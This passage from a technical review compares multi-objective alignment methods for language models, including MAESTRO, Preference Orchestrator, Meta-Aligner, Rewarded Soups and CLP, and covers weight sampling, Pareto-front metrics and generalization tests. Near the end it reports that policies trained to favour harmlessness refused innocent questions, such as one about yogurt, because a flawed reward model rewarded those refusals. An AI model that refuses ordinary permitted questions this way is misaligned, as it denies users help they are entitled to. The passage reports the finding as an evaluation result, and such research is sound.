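and take the weighted sum of these values as R_j. The function σ turns each difference into a number between 0 and 1, and τ sets how sharply it does so. With τ at 1, rewards of 2, 1 and −1 become 0.84, 0.57 and 0.08, where plain ranks would be 1, 0.5 and 0. The smoothing preserves some information about how far apart the responses are. Only the adversary uses these values, and the policy still trains on the original rewards.

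The replacement does not fully remove differences in scale. When rewards in a batch differ by much less than 1, σ is almost linear, so an objective with a wider spread still has more influence. This mattered little in practice, since rescaling each reward by its known range gave similar fronts, as did changing τ from 0.5 to 5. Lee and colleagues conclude that the ranks do not explain MAESTRO's results, and that their main benefit is that the developer does not need to know each reward's range.

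### Front quality and cost

Lee and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and report these average hypervolumes, with standard deviations. On BeaverTails, they paired harmlessness and humour each with helpfulness. The last column covers summaries of Reddit posts.

| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humour and helpfulness | Summary quality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
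| MAESTRO | 10.59 ± 0.22 | 8.87 ± 0.28 | 1.48 ± 0.11 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 ± 0.11 | 6.98 ± 0.37 | 1.47 ± 0.03 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 ± 0.08 | 5.54 ± 0.14 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |
| Panacea | 7.72 ± 0.32 | 4.46 ± 0.09 | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 ± 0.22 | 4.55 ± 0.49 | 1.32 ± 0.04 |

On BeaverTails, MAESTRO's lead is much larger than the variation between seeds. Its lowest weighted reward across settings, which the minimax objective is meant to raise, was also the highest of the methods compared. It was 0.76 for harmlessness and helpfulness, against 0.41 for Bone Soups, and 1.08 for humour and helpfulness, against 0.67. Bone Soups might have done somewhat better with its extrapolation step, which Lee and colleagues left out because the released code tunes it on data that overlap with the training set.

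On the summaries, however, MAESTRO only ties with Bone Soups on hypervolume, and three of the four rivals had a higher lowest reward. The two objectives barely conflict, so there is little trade-off to learn. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO's results all fell on a single point, and even the results from separate models for each weighting spread out only slightly.

The comparison with fixed alphas tests the adversary better than the table does, because the methods in the table differ in far more than how they draw weights. On harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO covered about the same range as (5, 5) and had a better trade-off at every point. On humour and helpfulness, it beat all three fixed choices by a large margin. But three values are a coarse search, and also trying 0.3 and 0.7 might have closed some of the gap.

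MAESTRO takes 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 18.53 for Rewarded Soups, 20.12 for Rewards-in-Context, 20.37 for Panacea and 101.94 for eleven separate models. It needs less time mostly because it trains one model in one pass. The adversary adds some compute, since it needs eight extra responses for every 64 used in training, but searching for a good fixed alpha would take more because each value tried needs another full run.

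The weight distribution also changes the effect of the KL penalty. A specialist gives its one reward full weight, while a shared policy with two objectives gives each reward a weight of about one half on average. The same β therefore restrains behaviour common to all weightings about twice as strongly in the shared policy. Lee and colleagues halved β from 0.2 to 0.1 to compensate and got better fronts on Anthropic-HH. They also let the policy drift further from the original model in those runs, so the smaller β may explain only part of the improvement.

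### Hard settings and undertrained settings

The adversary shifts training towards weights where the policy's weighted reward is low, but the reward may be low there because no policy could do better. In the earlier example with responses A and B, a policy that always picks the better one earns 0.90 when all the weight is on helpfulness, 0.80 when it is all on harmlessness, and only 0.63 at (5/9, 4/9), where the two responses tie. This policy cannot improve at any of these weights, yet the adversary would keep moving its training towards the middle.

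Regret, the gap between the policy's reward and the best achievable reward at the same weights, is a better measure of undertraining. Suppose a policy gets a reward of 0.75 at weights (1, 0) and 0.62 at (5/9, 4/9). It could gain 0.15 at the first setting and about 0.01 at the second, but the adversary would favour the second because its reward is lower. The smoothed ranks don't fix this, because a response written for one objective can rank near the top on it, while a balanced response tends to rank in the middle on both.

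Lee and colleagues found that weighted rewards on BeaverTails were far higher at the two extremes than near the centre, and they infer that the adversary concentrates on settings where the objectives conflict. But a perfectly trained policy would show the same pattern. The inference is also hard to reconcile with their own comparison of fixed alphas, in which concentrating on the centre gave the worst front for humour and helpfulness. One possible explanation is that MAESTRO starts with uniform draws, so the policy learns to respond to the weights before the distribution narrows. A developer could test this without an adversary by moving alpha along a preset path from (1, 1) towards values that concentrate on the centre. If the fronts matched MAESTRO's, the gradual change would explain MAESTRO's results.

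Lee and colleagues call the update a heuristic that shifts the draws towards weights with lower scores relative to the batch, and they rely on experiments to justify it. Using regret instead would require an estimate of the best achievable reward at each setting, and training a specialist to get one takes as much compute as training MAESTRO. An untested option that needs less compute is to track how much the reward at each setting has improved recently and draw more weights where it is still rising.

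### Predicting the weights from the prompt

MAESTRO draws its weights without looking at the prompt. Liu, Xu and colleagues argue that this wastes training on combinations that make little sense for a given question. Their Preference Orchestrator is a small network that reads the prompt and predicts suitable weights. Its training data are existing pairs of responses in which people marked the better one. The developer scores each preferred response with every reward model and converts the scores into target weights:

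$$w_k^* = \frac{e^{\,r_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,r_j/\tau}}$$

With the τ of 0.1 that they use, scores of 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness become weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

The conversion treats a high score as a sign that an objective matters, which can be wrong. A good answer about baking bread scores well on harmlessness because the question offers little chance to do harm, however much or little the person asking cares about harmlessness. The scores also need a common zero point. The usual reward-model loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 0.5 to every harmlessness score would leave the loss unchanged, but it would change the target weights in the example from (0.88, 0.12) to (0.05, 0.95). A developer would need to standardize the scores first, and even then the weights would depend on which responses were used to standardize them.

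To train a policy that takes weights, Liu, Xu and colleagues first fine-tune a model on existing responses, with each response's target weights in the prompt. The model then writes new responses for further training, using the network's predictions instead of random draws. On dialogue with equal weights, this method scored 0.57 on harmlessness and 2.10 on helpfulness, compared with 0.34 and 2.00 for Rewards-in-Context with random draws. With humour as a third objective, harmlessness rose from 0.03 to 0.47 and humour from 0.65 to 1.03, while helpfulness fell from 1.31 to 1.28. The method also puts weights in the prompt where Rewards-in-Context puts target scores, so the predictions may not account for the whole gain.

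They also present a theorem as proof that predicted weights beat fixed ones. The theorem gives a lower bound on how far each policy falls short of the ideal, and the bound for predicted weights shrinks towards zero as the training data grow. But a lower bound does not limit how large the shortfall can be, so the theorem does not show that the policy approaches the ideal.

### Learning the weights and the policy together

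*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the weight network alongside the policy. In each round, the network predicts weights for a prompt, the policy writes responses under them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring 70%. The policy trains on the kept responses, and then the network learns to predict weights that make those responses more likely under the policy. A second loss term pulls the network's predictions towards weights calculated from the reward scores.

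A small trained component converts the preference weights into a vector and adds it to the model's internal state just before the output layer. The vector is the same at every position in the text, so changing the weights raises or lowers each vocabulary entry's score by the same amount everywhere. This is a narrow form of control, but on dialogue with a four-billion-parameter model it produced better Pareto fronts than Rewarded Soups and Rewards-in-Context.

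Xu and colleagues also compared sources of weights for this stage of training. The jointly trained network did best, while weights calculated directly from reward scores did worse than random ones. Preference Orchestrator's network learns to imitate weights calculated from reward scores. The two set-ups differ, so the result does not refute the earlier method, but it weakens the case that such weights are better than random ones.

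### What the user loses

Both methods let users supply their own weights at inference. Preference Orchestrator also offers its predicted weights as a default, which helps users who don't know what numbers to enter. A second version of Preference Orchestrator leaves the weights out of the policy's input and uses the predictions only to combine the rewards in training. It raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 47%, from 41% with fixed equal weights, but users can't set their own weights in this version.

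Control can also weaken in the versions that do accept weights. If a network calculates the weights from the prompt, they add no information to it, so the policy can do well in training without using them. The initial fine-tuning in Preference Orchestrator partly protects against this, because its weights come from the response and can differ between two answers to the same prompt. In the later rounds, however, a prompt about weapons might always come with a high harmlessness weight, so a user who entered a low one would be asking for a combination those rounds never covered.

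The prompt also can't show who is asking. The hunter and the teacher in the opening example want different answers to the same question about which animals to hunt, but a network that reads only the question must give both the same weights. A developer could keep the predicted weights as defaults but draw the training weights independently of the prompt, so that the policy is trained on the same question with many different weights.

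## Testing the policy on weights it was not trained on

Users will eventually ask for something the training did not include, however the developer draws the training weights. A user may enter a weight of 0.65 when the policy was trained only on multiples of 0.1, or ask for humour when it was trained only on helpfulness and harmlessness. Papers use "generalization" for several such cases, and a policy can handle one but fail at another.

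| Test | Used in training | Used in the test |
|---|---|---|
| New weights between trained ones | Helpfulness weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 | A helpfulness weight of 0.65 |
| A region never sampled | Helpfulness weights from 0 to 0.6 | A helpfulness weight of 0.9 |
| New objectives | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Helpfulness and humour |
| New reward models | One pair of reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness | A different pair for the same two objectives |

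### What a sweep in tenths can show

Most of the results so far come from a sweep, in which researchers run the policy at helpfulness weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. MO-ODPO rounds its training weights to one decimal place, so it trained on those same 11 settings. MOC also trained on the 11 settings it used in its main comparison. These sweeps measure how well a policy learned its training settings, not how it behaves at weights between them, such as 0.65.

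When a method draws real-valued weights during training, it is less clear whether a test weight counts as unseen. CLP will almost never draw exactly 0.7, so 0.7 is technically an unseen weight. But it will draw many values very close to 0.7, so success there is hardly more impressive than success at a trained weight. MAESTRO writes its weights as percentages. If it rounds them to whole numbers, as in the examples Lee and colleagues give, two objectives have 101 possible prefixes. With uniform draws, each prefix, including all 11 in the sweep, would appear about 300 times in the 30,000 BeaverTails prompts.

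With typed weights, testing at 0.65 changes the format as well as the value. A policy trained on tenths has only received one digit after the decimal point, so it might do badly at 0.65 because of the extra digit rather than the value. A developer can check this by also typing 0.60. If the responses match those at 0.6, the extra digit is probably harmless. Learned prefixes and weight-dependent parameters avoid this problem because they use the weight as a number rather than as text.

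### Hypervolume, weighted reward and order

Suppose a policy's average scores are (0.9, 0.3) at one setting and (0.6, 0.7) at another. With a reference point of (0, 0), each pair of scores covers a rectangle. The areas are 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the rectangles overlap in an area of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The hypervolume is therefore 0.27 + 0.42 − 0.18 = 0.51.

The weights do not appear anywhere in this calculation. A policy that gave each user the response meant for the other would have the same hypervolume. The mean weighted reward, which Lee and colleagues call the inner product, catches the mistake. It multiplies the scores at each setting by the weights the user asked for and then averages over the settings. The table compares three policies at weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8):

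| Policy | Scores at (0.8, 0.2) | Scores at (0.2, 0.8) | Hypervolume | Mean weighted reward | Gap between settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the weights | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Reverses them | (0.6, 0.7) | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Ignores them | (0.6, 0.7) | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.06 |

The last column is the difference between the highest and lowest weighted rewards across the settings. The policy that ignores the weights has the smallest gap here, so a small gap can be misread as even treatment of users. Lee and colleagues warn about this and consider the gap together with the lowest weighted reward and the front.

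Hypervolume and mean weighted reward can rank real methods very differently. Lee and colleagues compared five methods on the Reddit summaries over several seeds. Panacea had the lowest hypervolume (0.79, against 1.48 for MAESTRO) but the highest mean weighted reward (0.67, against 0.60). Its weighted reward was about 2.5 at its best setting and −0.6 at its worst, so a few very good settings raised the average.

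Hypervolumes from different papers are also not comparable. Lee and colleagues place the reference point slightly below the lowest score that any method in the comparison received on each objective. Adding one very bad method would move that point and change every other method's hypervolume.

Neither measure directly checks that a score rises when its weight does. Karouzos and Aletras count reversals, steps in the sweep where an objective's weight goes up but its average score goes down. On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix had one reversal in helpfulness and none in harmlessness, while typed weights had three in helpfulness and two in harmlessness. On the mathematics task with Qwen3.6-27B, LambdaMix had no reversals. As the weight on accuracy rose, accuracy climbed from 47% to 95%, and the share of formatting instructions followed fell from 98% to about 75%.

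A low number of reversals does not prove that the weight controls the policy, because a policy that always gives the same response has none. On the comment-rewriting task, one version of LambdaMix had identical average scores at five of the 11 weight settings. Developers should therefore also report the range of scores and the number of ties.

Reversals can also come from noise, so a count of them needs an error estimate. With typed weights, Qwen3.5-9B's helpfulness score moved by 0.30 over ten steps, or about 0.03 per step. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the test uses 2,000 prompts. The difference between two averages then has a standard error of about 0.06 if the errors are independent. A true rise of 0.03 would look like a fall about a third of the time, producing roughly three reversals in ten steps even if the policy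 were perfectly ordered. LambdaMix's steps averaged 0.19, so this much noise would rarely reverse them.

With three objectives, even a perfect policy can fail an order check that expects an objective's score never to fall when its weight rises. Suppose the policy can write only two responses, with scores of (0.25, 0.50, 0) and (0.20, 0.15, 1). At weights of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the weighted rewards are 0.35 and 0.33, so the first response is best. Moving 0.2 of weight from the second objective to the first gives weights of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and rewards of 0.30 and 0.34. The second response is now best, so the score on the first objective falls from 0.25 to 0.20 even though its weight has doubled.

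The check works if the developer raises one weight and shrinks the others in proportion, here to (0.4, 0.45, 0.15). A policy that maximizes the weighted sum then never lowers the score whose weight went up. A penalty for drifting from the original model allows exceptions when the objectives usually rise and fall together. For example, if one reward is always three times another, shifting weight to the smaller one shrinks the weighted sum relative to the penalty, so the policy stays closer to the original model and both scores can drop.

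### New weights between trained ones

He and colleagues tested MOC on random weights between its trained settings and found the results in the right order. MOC's penalty for deviating from the user's numbers applied only at the trained settings, so this is good evidence that a language model can interpolate between numbers in its prompt.

Even a policy that orders its responses perfectly could write worse ones at a helpfulness weight of 0.65 than at 0.6 or 0.7. A stricter test is to check whether rounding the weight would have given the user better results. Suppose the policy's average scores are (0.70, 0.60) at a helpfulness weight of 0.6 and (0.76, 0.48) at 0.7. For a user whose true weights are (0.65, 0.35), the weighted totals are 0.665 and 0.662. If the policy's total is below 0.665 when the prompt contains 0.65, the application should round that user's weight to 0.6. This comparison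 requires one more run of the policy, but no extra training or reference model.

In the risk-level experiment by Liu, Wu and colleagues, parameter conditioning beat typed input at levels left out of training. However, the experiment used a very small model and did not include a learned prefix.

### When merging reaches weights nobody trained on

Rewarded Soups is a natural test of preference weights that were not used in training. Each specialist model trains with all the weight on one objective, so every mixed setting is new when the application averages their parameters. Although the averaged parameters lie between those of the specialists, the method extrapolates beyond what was trained, because no specialist was rewarded for a compromise between objectives.

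Theory gives one case in which this costs nothing, the logit mixing described earlier. With a drift penalty, the ideal specialist for objective k multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r_k / β) and rescales. Taking logarithms and averaging over the specialists in the proportions w gives

$$\sum_k w_k \log \pi^*_k(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y) + c(x)$$

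where c(x) does not depend on the response. The original model's term appears once because the weights sum to 1. The right-hand side is the logarithm of the ideal policy for weights w, apart from a constant that disappears on rescaling. Mixing the logits of perfect specialists over whole responses is therefore exact at every weighting, including those nobody trained on. Averaging parameters has no such guarantee, though Wang, Kidambi and colleagues treat the theory as a useful guide to it.

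Real specialists are imperfect, and small errors can have a larger effect in the mixture. Suppose the helpfulness specialist should give some response a probability of 1 in 10,000 but gives it 1 in 100,000. This barely affects the specialist's own average reward, because it almost never writes that response. But in an even mixture, the error makes the response about three times (√10) less likely relative to the others, even though the mixture may need to use it often.

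Wang, Kidambi and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting loss. If each specialist is within ε of the best achievable value for its own objective, the mixture's shortfall is at most ε times a factor that depends on how much the specialists overlap. For two objectives, part of that factor is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\max_y\left(\frac{\pi_2(y)}{\pi_1(y)}\right)^{\lambda} + \lambda\,\max_y\left(\frac{\pi_1(y)}{\pi_2(y)}\right)^{1-\lambda}$$

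where λ is the weight on the second objective. In the earlier example with responses A and B and a β of 0.1, the ideal specialists give A probabilities of 98.2% and 0.7%. The largest ratios are about 147 for A and 55 for B, so at even weights the expression is about 10. With a β of 0.01, it is in the tens of billions, and the bound no longer limits anything.

This is an upper limit, so actual losses may be far smaller. The full bound also has a term that grows as the specialists' smallest probabilities shrink, which makes it very loose for language models. In practice, the bound suggests that merging is safest when the specialists have not moved far apart.

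### The response neither specialist gives

Wang, Kidambi and colleagues also construct a case in which merging fails. A prompt has three possible responses, with rewards of 1, 0 and 0.75 on the first objective and 0, 1 and 0.75 on the second. If the first objective has weight w, the weighted rewards are w, 1 − w and 0.75, so the third response is the best for every w between 0.25 and 0.75, half the range.

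Without a drift penalty, the first specialist always gives the first response and the second always gives the second. Neither gives the third, so no rule for combining their outputs can produce it. With even weights, choosing between the specialists at random earns 0.5, while the third response would earn 0.75.

The hunting question from the opening is similar. A list with advice about laws and licences suits a user who weights helpfulness and harmlessness equally, but training a model solely for helpfulness or solely for harmlessness does not encourage that answer.

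This seems to contradict the result that mixing perfect specialists is exact. The difference is the drift penalty. If the original model gives all three responses equally often and β is 0.1, the probabilities are as follows:

| Policy | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal specialist for the first objective | 92.4% | 0.004% | 7.6% |
| Ideal specialist for the second objective | 0.004% | 92.4% | 7.6% |
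| Even mixture of their logits | 7% | 7% | 86% |

The third response dominates the mixture because it is the only one that both specialists give a reasonable probability. With a β of 0.01, the ideal specialists would still mix correctly, but each would give the third response a probability of about 1 in 70 billion. No training run would sample a response that rare, so nothing would keep its probability at the right level. A weak penalty therefore fails in much the same way as no penalty.

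When Wang, Kidambi and colleagues ran the three-response example, CLP found the best policy and Rewarded Soups did not. CLP trains on mixed weights, so whenever it samples the third response at an even weighting, that response earns the highest reward.

### Results at intermediate weights

The test with three rewards on news summaries suggests that this matters outside a toy problem. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues tested 13 weightings, and the full version of CLP consistently beat Rewarded Soups at the ten that gave weight to more than one reward.

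CLP was trained on weights drawn from the whole range, so only Rewarded Soups was tested on intermediate weights it had not been trained on. The comparison measures the benefit of training on intermediate weights. It does not show how CLP would behave in a region it had never sampled.

The gain over merging seems to persist in larger models, although merging improves too. In the two-reward tests on T5, Rewarded Soups moved closer to CLP as the models grew, but a clear gap remained at 770 million parameters. On helpfulness and harmlessness with Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-27B, Karouzos and Aletras found that for every merged model they evaluated, some LambdaMix setting was better on at least one objective and no worse on the other. On the comment-rewriting task with Qwen3.5-9B, plain averaging remained competitive at some balances. Merging is thus often usable at weights that were not used in training,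 but it usually performs worse than training on those weights.

### Withholding a region on purpose

A developer can test a single conditioned policy more directly by leaving part of the weight range out of training. This can be the middle, such as helpfulness weights from 0.4 to 0.6, or one end, such as everything above 0.6. The end is harder, as the A/B example shows. With a β of 0.1 and a helpfulness weight of w, the ideal log odds of A over B are 9w − 5. They are −1.4 at a weight of 0.4 and 0.4 at a weight of 0.6, and a straight line through those values correctly gives 4 at a weight of 1.

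Suppose the policy is slightly wrong at the trained settings, with log odds of −1.6 and 0.6. The straight line through these values gives 5 at a weight of 1, so errors of 0.2 at the trained settings grow to an error of 1. Halfway between the trained settings, the line's error would be at most 0.2. A real policy need not follow a straight line, which adds to the risk beyond the trained range.

The input methods might also fail differently. If training never includes a helpfulness weight above 0.6, the typed prefixes never contain "Helpfulness: 0.8" but often contain "Harmlessness: 0.8". The policy could transfer what it learned about 0.8 from one field to the other, or treat the combination as unfamiliar. A plain learned projection would extrapolate linearly to new embeddings, and a mixture of adapters would extrapolate linearly to new parameters, but the model would not have used those values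 in training.

No study discussed so far appears to have held out a region of weights during training and compared how typed text, learned prefixes and weight-dependent parameters perform on it. The closest result for weight-dependent parameters comes from a control experiment by Karouzos and Aletras. They trained only on an even mixture of the adapters and found that other mixtures barely changed the scores. Training on a single mixture is an extreme case, because a policy trained on mixtures from 0 to 0.6 would at least have learned which adapter serves which objective.

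A useful experiment would train the same base model twice with each input method, once on the full range of weights and once with a region left out. For each method, comparing the two versions on weights from that region would measure how much performance drops without training there. Comparing only the versions trained without the region would mix that drop with differences in how well the methods work in general.

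### New objectives

A user who types the weights as text can include an objective that was not in training, for example by writing "Be 80% humorous, 20% helpful" to a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness. Learned prefixes and weight-dependent parameters do not allow this, because they have inputs only for the training objectives.

Lee and colleagues tested this with MAESTRO by taking the policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness, changing only the text in front of the question, and scoring its responses on humour and helpfulness. They also did the reverse, on both BeaverTails and Anthropic-HH. The policies' scores traced most of a front on the pair of objectives they had not been trained on. The model before training barely changed its responses when given the same prompts, and its scores covered a range a fifth to a quarter as wide.

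The MAESTRO paper concludes that the model learns to read a stated preference and act on it, rather than just learning a mapping tied to its training objectives. The result supports this, but both pairs of objectives include helpfulness, so only one objective in each test was new. The new text also explained what that objective meant. For humour, it described brief, casual replies with quick clarifying questions or playful asides, and the humour classifier favours short, casual replies over long, detailed ones. A policy that had learned to write less as the weight on helpfulness fell would therefore score higher on humour without understanding the request.

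The developer could separate these explanations with a control that keeps the original harmlessness and helpfulness text, runs the same sweep and scores the responses on humour. If the humour scores covered an equally wide range, the word "humorous" and its description would have contributed little. A new objective unrelated to length, such as formality, would also make a stronger test.

*MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses new objectives more directly. It leaves the policy unchanged and trains a second model to edit the policy's responses. This editor receives the question, the policy's answer and a list of objectives described in words, and writes a better answer. Because it works only on text, it can also edit responses from models whose parameters are not public.

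The training data come from pairs of responses to the same question, with a judgment for each objective. If one response is more helpful and the other more harmless, the pair yields two examples. The first trains the editor to turn the less helpful response into the more helpful one, with helpfulness as the stated objective. The second trains it to make the reverse edit, with harmlessness as the stated objective. Pairs that tie on an objective become examples with an instruction to write an equally good answer. Yang, Liu and colleagues also shuffle the order of the objectives. Because the list changes from example to example, training encourages the editor to use it.

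The smallest MetaAligner editor has 1.1 billion parameters. On Anthropic-HH, it raised Llama-2-Chat 70B's win rate against the dataset's own answers by about 12 percentage points on average for objectives in the training data, as judged by GPT-4. The MetaAligner paper also reports that the method can handle six unseen objectives at once while maintaining its performance on the trained ones.

An editor that improved every answer would also raise win rates on new objectives, even if it ignored their descriptions. The gain is evidence that the editor follows a description only if it exceeds the gain without that description. MetaAligner also takes no numeric weights, so a user can include or omit an objective but cannot give it a 70% share. Its results therefore cover generalization to new objective names but not to new weights, and a weight-conditioned policy has to handle both.

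### New reward models

A policy can follow its weights perfectly according to the reward models used in training and still not deliver what users mean by helpful or harmless. The developer can test for this with little extra work by rescoring the responses from an existing sweep with different reward models. The comparisons of CLP and MO-ODPO judged by Gemini served a similar purpose but covered only two weightings each.

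Lee and colleagues rescored the harmlessness and helpfulness responses from every method in their comparison with a new reward model for each objective. MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both BeaverTails and Anthropic-HH. On both datasets, the Rewards-in-Context front collapsed to well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning, although Rewards-in-Context had trained well under the original reward models.

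They attribute the collapse to supervised training on target scores, which they say ties the policy to particular reward models. This is plausible, but the methods trained by reinforcement learning also depended on the original reward models, and the test does not show which part of the supervised procedure caused the difference. Rescoring the model before and after its online rounds would help show whether those rounds contributed, since they use the same scores again to select responses.

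The test also exposed a fault in the original harmlessness reward model. When harmlessness had most of the weight on Anthropic-HH, the policies refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original model rewarded these refusals, but the new one penalized them, so a response's score could change from positive to negative. As a result, every method's front got worse on both objectives in the half that favored harmlessness.

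The policies had learned what their reward model rewarded, and their sweeps under that model showed no problem. Lee and colleagues therefore treat BeaverTails as the cleaner comparison, because its questions are mostly harmful and refusing is usually right. The Anthropic-HH result is the more relevant warning for a developer whose users mostly ask ordinary questions.
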